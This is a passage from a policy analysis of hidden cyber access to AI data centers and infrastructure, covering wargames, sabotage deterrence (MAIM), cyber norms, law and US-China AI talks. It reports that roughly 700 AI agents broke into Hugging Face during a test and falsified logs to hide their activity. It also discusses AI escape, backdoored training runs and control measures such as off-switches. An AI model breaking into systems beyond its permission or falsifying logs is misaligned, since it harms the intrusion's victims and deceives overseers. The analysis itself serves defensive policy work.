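CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the most recent relevant game, which CSIS ran on 21 July 2026. Members of two House committees played the US, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, when Chinese forces were effectively quarantining Taiwan and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that troops would need.

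Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI and the data it relies on, such as stolen credentials, false sensor readings and logistics software. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

1. The lawmakers spread their defenses widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days.
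2. The lawmakers protected the main transport hubs. The agent attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the technology firms that connect shippers with the government.
3. The agent went after undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, including its training data and the steps at which humans approve its decisions.

The lawmakers in the war game were warned of an attack that had not yet happened, which is roughly the situation considered here, and they spent their tokens on defense. The game asked them to do that, so their choice is weak evidence that they would not have struck first. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they also weighed how to respond to the simulated attacks. This was one game with one artificial opponent, which attacked AI systems that were moving cargo, and nobody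 attacked an AI developer.

RAND's exercises deal more directly with the race for AGI. In one, participants had to advise the US government about a crash program in China and a request for support from an American AI company. Smith and colleagues report that participants often called for more investment and looser energy rules, and looked for ways to give AI labs sensitive or classified data. They also had to judge whether the technical claims on both sides were true. Their instinct was to speed up, though some also favored a more aggressive response. Smith and colleagues ran the other exercise four times, asking a simulated committee of the president's top security advisers to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

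The games Abecassis described come closest to MAIM. In them, both sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects and carried on. Those players had to cope with damage, and no published game seems to have tested how a government reacts when it finds the access before anything has broken.

Researchers could easily run that game by borrowing the design of the nuclear one. Every group would learn that a rival's hackers were inside the control systems of a large data center. Half would be told that the site trained ordinary commercial models, and half that it was a few months from a decisive lead. The researchers could run both versions with and without a naval standoff. If groups in the standoff chose to use missiles only when the site was close to a decisive lead, that would support the fears about MAIM much better than anything published so far.

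### The discoveries that would be most informative

The most useful real case would be access found during a military standoff, and the war with Iran comes closest. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Congress in written testimony that Iranian state hackers and sympathetic criminals had targeted American infrastructure since the fighting began in early 2026. Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, lists transportation, health care, water, energy and finance among the sectors targeted. Mullin said past Iranian attacks were localized and did minimal damage to poorly protected facilities.

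The United States and Iran were already at war, so finding an Iranian hacker in a water plant could not start one. Iran is also much weaker than China. The study of the three wargames expected fear of rapid escalation to restrain participants more against a near-equal than against Iran, which would make American behavior towards Iran a poor guide to a crisis over Taiwan. The United States could react more or less strongly in the Taiwan case, because a more dangerous opponent makes escalation riskier but also makes its access to the power grid more alarming.

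If a leading AI developer discovered such access, the government might not hear about it in time. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology, the New York Times reported the following year. OpenAI's executives did not tell the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but the company made that judgment alone, and it would have been much harder to make if the hacker had been in the cooling controls.

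When Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, it did not know that the intruders were AI agents from another American company. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own models had probably done it during a test. During a blockade, four days would be a long time to wait to learn who had broken into a company training a model for the Pentagon.

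The break-in at the national laboratories is the best hint of how Washington might treat a purely Chinese case. The government treated the breach as spying and seized QTFY's domains almost two years later. It could wait that long because no one has suggested that the hackers were in a position to stop anything. The harder case would be a Chinese foothold in the power or cooling controls of a site where an American company was training its most advanced model.

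## Whether access can be removed, restrained or banned

An AI company that finds Chinese hackers in its cooling controls will want to remove them, whatever their purpose. Its government can help companies remove such access and limit the damage it could do, exchange promises with rival states to stay out of certain targets, or try to have planted access outlawed.

### Removal and hardening

Intruders who rely on a network's own tools leave little to delete, so evicting them mostly means replacing stolen passwords, closing remote connections and rebuilding the systems that decide who may log in. Defenders have to do this nearly all at once, because an intruder who notices a partial clean-up can use whatever access is left. At a utility, that may mean taking control systems out of service, which is easier in peacetime, when mild weather keeps demand low, than during a blockade. Early eviction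 also avoids pushing an attacker to use its access before losing it, since an attacker is very unlikely to start a war in a quiet year just to avoid losing access.

Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the others, which makes any foothold that defenders miss less useful. At an AI company, it would mean separate administrators and logins for the chips, the cooling and the power supply, and for each site. Switching to manual control also helps at a substation, as Ukrainian crews showed in 2015, but it is much harder at a giant data center.

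A spare transformer is probably the cheapest protection against the worst outages. A large one costs several million dollars, a small fraction of the cost of a building full of AI chips, but the owner has to order it long before it is needed. In the earlier example, a six-month outage tripled the length of a 90-day training run. If crews could install a spare already on site in three weeks, the run would take only 23% longer. American utilities pool spares, but the program their trade association has run since 2006 requires members to sell to each other only after a terrorist attack and a presidential emergency declaration. A cyberattack on one company's substation might not qualify.

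Removing an intruder's access can't undo every kind of harm. Delaney points out that China could plant hidden code in an American training run, or just claim to have, and the US might then hesitate to use its own models for military work. A company could replace every password and still not know whether the claim was true.

People who think planted access makes crises more dangerous can support all these measures, as can people who want the US to win the race. Supporters of MAIM cannot easily do so, because their proposal needs data centers to stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that heavy hardening may look like a bid for dominance. For readers who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney suggests not pursuing "cybersecurity level 5", so that rivals can see into AI projects and stop them by hacking instead of bombing. For those who prefer the race, he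 suggests hardening data centers in advance and spreading training across sites, though he notes that hardening would take so much time and money that China might catch up.

Level 5 is the top of a scale that RAND researchers published in 2024 for protecting model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, level 4 should stop most operations by leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 should stop even their top-priority ones. The researchers thought nobody could reach level 5 yet, so Delaney's advice concerns a level of protection that companies have yet to build.

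According to Barnett and Scher, threats of sabotage work only if security is strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. That narrow range is somewhere around level 3 or 4 on the RAND scale. Aiming for it assumes that governments will stay much better at hacking than everyone else, and AI hacking tools may be closing the gap. A company also can't choose which governments get in, since security that China can get through will probably let in Russia too.

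Weak security also makes it easier for an AI system to escape. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A policy of leaving AI companies open to intruders is hard to reconcile with MAIM's aim of preventing a loss of control.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the RAND scale is about theft of the model. Strict logins and encryption on the chips don't protect the substation outside the fence. A government that believed in MAIM could let companies protect their models as well as they can, and ask only that they not build private power plants or bury their sites. Its rivals would then have to rely on inspections to learn when a project had become dangerous. They would also lose the ability to tamper quietly, which seems to be the best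 way to delay a training run without breaking heavy equipment. They could still cut the power, but an owner with a spare transformer could recover in weeks.

### Promises to leave some targets alone

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the US, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' behavior online in peacetime, and the General Assembly endorsed them. Under one norm, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. A state can keep a foothold without breaking this norm as long as it does not use it to do either. Another norm is closer to covering footholds themselves. Under it, states should prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in technology products, which would apply much better to a back door in an inverter than to a stolen password.

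States have broken the infrastructure norm even where it clearly applies. In December 2015, about six months after the experts finished their work, hackers blacked out part of Ukraine. The US and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia could argue that it was already in a conflict with Ukraine, but if the investigators are right that it also carried out the attack on Poland ten years later, it had no such excuse there.

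The New York Times reported in September 2015 that the US and China were negotiating a firmer promise, under which neither would be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure with cyberweapons in peacetime. When Obama and Xi met a few days later, they announced no such promise and instead welcomed the UN experts' report. Even the firmer promise would have covered only attacks, leaving each side free to prepare them.

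A narrower pledge could put the power and cooling of AI sites off limits to break-ins as well as attacks. The two sides would need to agree which sites count. India and Pakistan have similarly exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, through several military clashes, under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. A list of AI sites would give away little, since satellites can see them and Epoch AI already ranks the largest. But a break-in can go unnoticed, unlike the attacks that the India-Pakistan agreement covers.

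Such a pledge would still allow spying on AI companies, which should make it easier to keep. It would make ordinary months calmer, but a violation discovered during a crisis would be much more frightening. In the earlier blockade example, officials were three times as likely to find hackers in a utility if an attack was coming as if one wasn't, so a find raised their estimate of the chance of an attack from 30% to 56%. Suppose the pledge usually kept hackers out of cooling controls unless their government was preparing to attack, so that a find became ten times as likely before an attack. A find would then raise the same officials' estimate from 30% to 81%.

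The usual model for a pledge like this is a rule against hacking nuclear command systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that the major powers agree to stay out of each other's command systems, and Dakota Cary thinks states with serious hacking programs already treat interference with those systems as a red line. Such restraint makes sense because each side is safer when its rival is sure of controlling its own weapons. For a similar reason, the US and the Soviet Union promised in 1972 not to interfere with each other's spy satellites.

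AI data centers are different, because a state that fears a rival's superintelligence does not want the rival to feel secure about building it. Supporters of MAIM could still accept a partial pledge. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that only run consumer services, and to spare the latter. A promise to leave ordinary cloud sites alone would not weaken MAIM and would protect hospitals and banks that rent computing there. But the promise would be hard to apply, because a company can train a model and serve customers in the same building.

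In September 2015 Beijing and Washington pledged not to steal trade secrets to help their own companies, and that pledge is the best test of whether they keep such promises. The security company FireEye reported the following June that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganization of the military and American exposure of Chinese hackers. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

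The pledge probably contributed to a couple of years of restraint, at a time when the US was threatening sanctions and trade relations were fairly good. A pledge on dormant access would be harder to enforce, because stolen designs eventually turn up in a competitor's products, while unused access may never be discovered.

### What the law says about an implant that has done nothing

No treaty mentions planted access, so governments argue from general rules. The most basic is that states must respect each other's sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether a hacker violates it by entering a foreign network without doing harm.

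| Position | Who holds it | What the victim of a dormant implant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized entry by a state is itself a breach of sovereignty | The African Union (2024); France (2019) comes close | Countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally be illegal, to make the intruder stop |
| Entry is a breach only if its effects are more than negligible | Germany (2021) | Probably only unfriendly but legal acts, such as sanctions |
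| No specific rule of sovereignty forbids it | United Kingdom (2018); the US (2020) leans this way | Unfriendly but legal acts |

Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, set out the US position that there was not enough consistent state practice to conclude that international law generally prohibits cyber operations on another state's territory without its consent. That position suits a country with a large hacking force of its own, but it also means that Washington would struggle to call Volt Typhoon's dormant footholds illegal. China has championed sovereignty in cyberspace for years, which is hard to reconcile with keeping hackers in another country's water systems.

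The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the most widely cited study of international law and cyber operations, reports that its independent lawyers disagreed on whether installing a back door breaches sovereignty if it causes no damage. They agreed that spying in peacetime is not illegal in itself, although the way a state does it may be. That helps anyone who plants access, because the victim usually can't show that the intruder wanted more than information.

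The United Nations Charter also forbids threats of force. The Tallinn Manual treats a threat as something communicated, openly or by implication, so a hidden implant would not count. Deterrence requires the holder to mention the implant, and doing so would bring the holder closer to breaking the law. If Wang Lei meant his remarks in Geneva as a warning that China would wreck American ports, they were arguably closer to an unlawful threat than the intrusions were. Most governments would probably not consider stopping a training run for two days a use of force, but they might consider destroying a transformer one.

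The same lawyers considered when a victim may strike first in self-defense. They thought an attack is not imminent if a state has only gained the ability to attack later. It becomes imminent if the state has decided to use the malware and the victim is about to lose its chance to defend itself. This is sensible, but it makes the law depend on the intruder's intentions, which the victim can't see.

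An outright ban would therefore need a new agreement. People who think planted access mainly causes crises and arms races would favor a ban. Those who think the access keeps the peace would oppose it, as would military planners on both sides. Skeptics see the access as mostly preparation for war, with little value as a threat, so they think a ban would give up little leverage. But a government that expects a war has the strongest reason to cheat on a ban.

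### Checking that access is gone

Nobody can prove that a network contains no hidden implant. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that hackers are in a utility's control systems and order a search that would find them 70% of the time. If it finds nothing, there is still a 23% chance that the hackers are there. A state accused of planting access has an even harder task, since it would have to show that it has no way into any of thousands of foreign networks.

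Arms control inspectors usually have to enter the other country to inspect its missiles. Planted access sits in the victim's own network, so the victim can search for it without anyone's permission. The searches can also be imperfect. In the earlier ten-year example, cheating on an agreement was no longer worthwhile if the victim found the access within five years. If defenders search once a year, a chance of about one in six of finding the access each time is enough to reduce the average time it stays hidden to five of the ten years.

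This encouraging result assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the intruder. But a method that missed an intruder last year will probably miss the same one again. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for five years, which suggests that many utilities' chances of detection were well below one in six. The example also gives hidden access the same value every year. A government that expected to use it once, to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, might accept a high risk of getting caught.

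Finding an implant doesn't establish who planted it. Shared forensic findings would help if both sides trusted them, but a government that shares its evidence also shows the intruder how it was caught. China's virus response center has already answered American findings on Volt Typhoon with its own, in which it blames a criminal gang. In 2017 RAND researchers proposed an independent international body to investigate cyberattacks, but no such body exists. One might not end disputes over attribution, since competent investigators still disagree over which Russian group attacked Poland.

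Outside inspection would do more to address the reasons for planting access than the access itself. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect data centers by reading the code and commands there, and report only whether the site is building a dangerous new model. Human inspectors would be more likely to learn company secrets. But a government that accepted AI inspections would have to let a rival approve software that runs inside its most sensitive data centers, and it would suspect that software of giving the rival a foothold.

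The MAIM paper also mentions joint off-switches that would let states halt a project together. If each side openly held an agreed way to stop the other's most dangerous training runs, it would have much less use for hidden access, and the other side could not disable the switch by changing a password. This looks like the best way to keep what MAIM's supporters want without the dangers of secrecy. But it would require more trust than the two governments have, and the switch would be a very attractive target for hackers. Barnett and Scher, who favor a broader international system for halting dangerous AI work, rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and low in one with such a system, though they concede that the system would be difficult to set up.

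### The US-China AI dialogue

Biden and Xi authorized talks on AI between their countries after meeting in California in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at the 2024 session in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, alarmed both governments.

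Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of talks in September 2026. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, says they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House announcement gave no opening date for the AI incident channel, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

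The two leaders met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

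The announced terms do not mention access planted in infrastructure, and the governments have not publicly defined an "incident". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or cause heavy economic losses, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that knocks a hospital offline. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks. Access that a human hacker has planted in a cooling system but not yet used is neither an accident nor an attack, and it has harmed nobody.

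The channel could still help with some of the dangers of planted access. If a transformer burned at a Chinese data center during a dispute, Beijing could ask Washington about it before retaliating. An American denial would prove little on its own, but the call would give engineers time to examine the wreckage. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction". But he thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

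Past hotlines give limited grounds for hope. In 2013 Obama and Putin set up a direct line for cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the US election. By the American account, Russian hackers were inside American energy companies at the time and continued their work. In February 2023, just after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

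A broader agreement looks remote. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A smaller step would be to define an incident to include an intrusion into the power or cooling controls of an AI site, even if it has caused no damage. Washington would then have to decide whether to tell Beijing what it had found. It would probably evict the hackers first, because telling Beijing would warn them that they had been caught.
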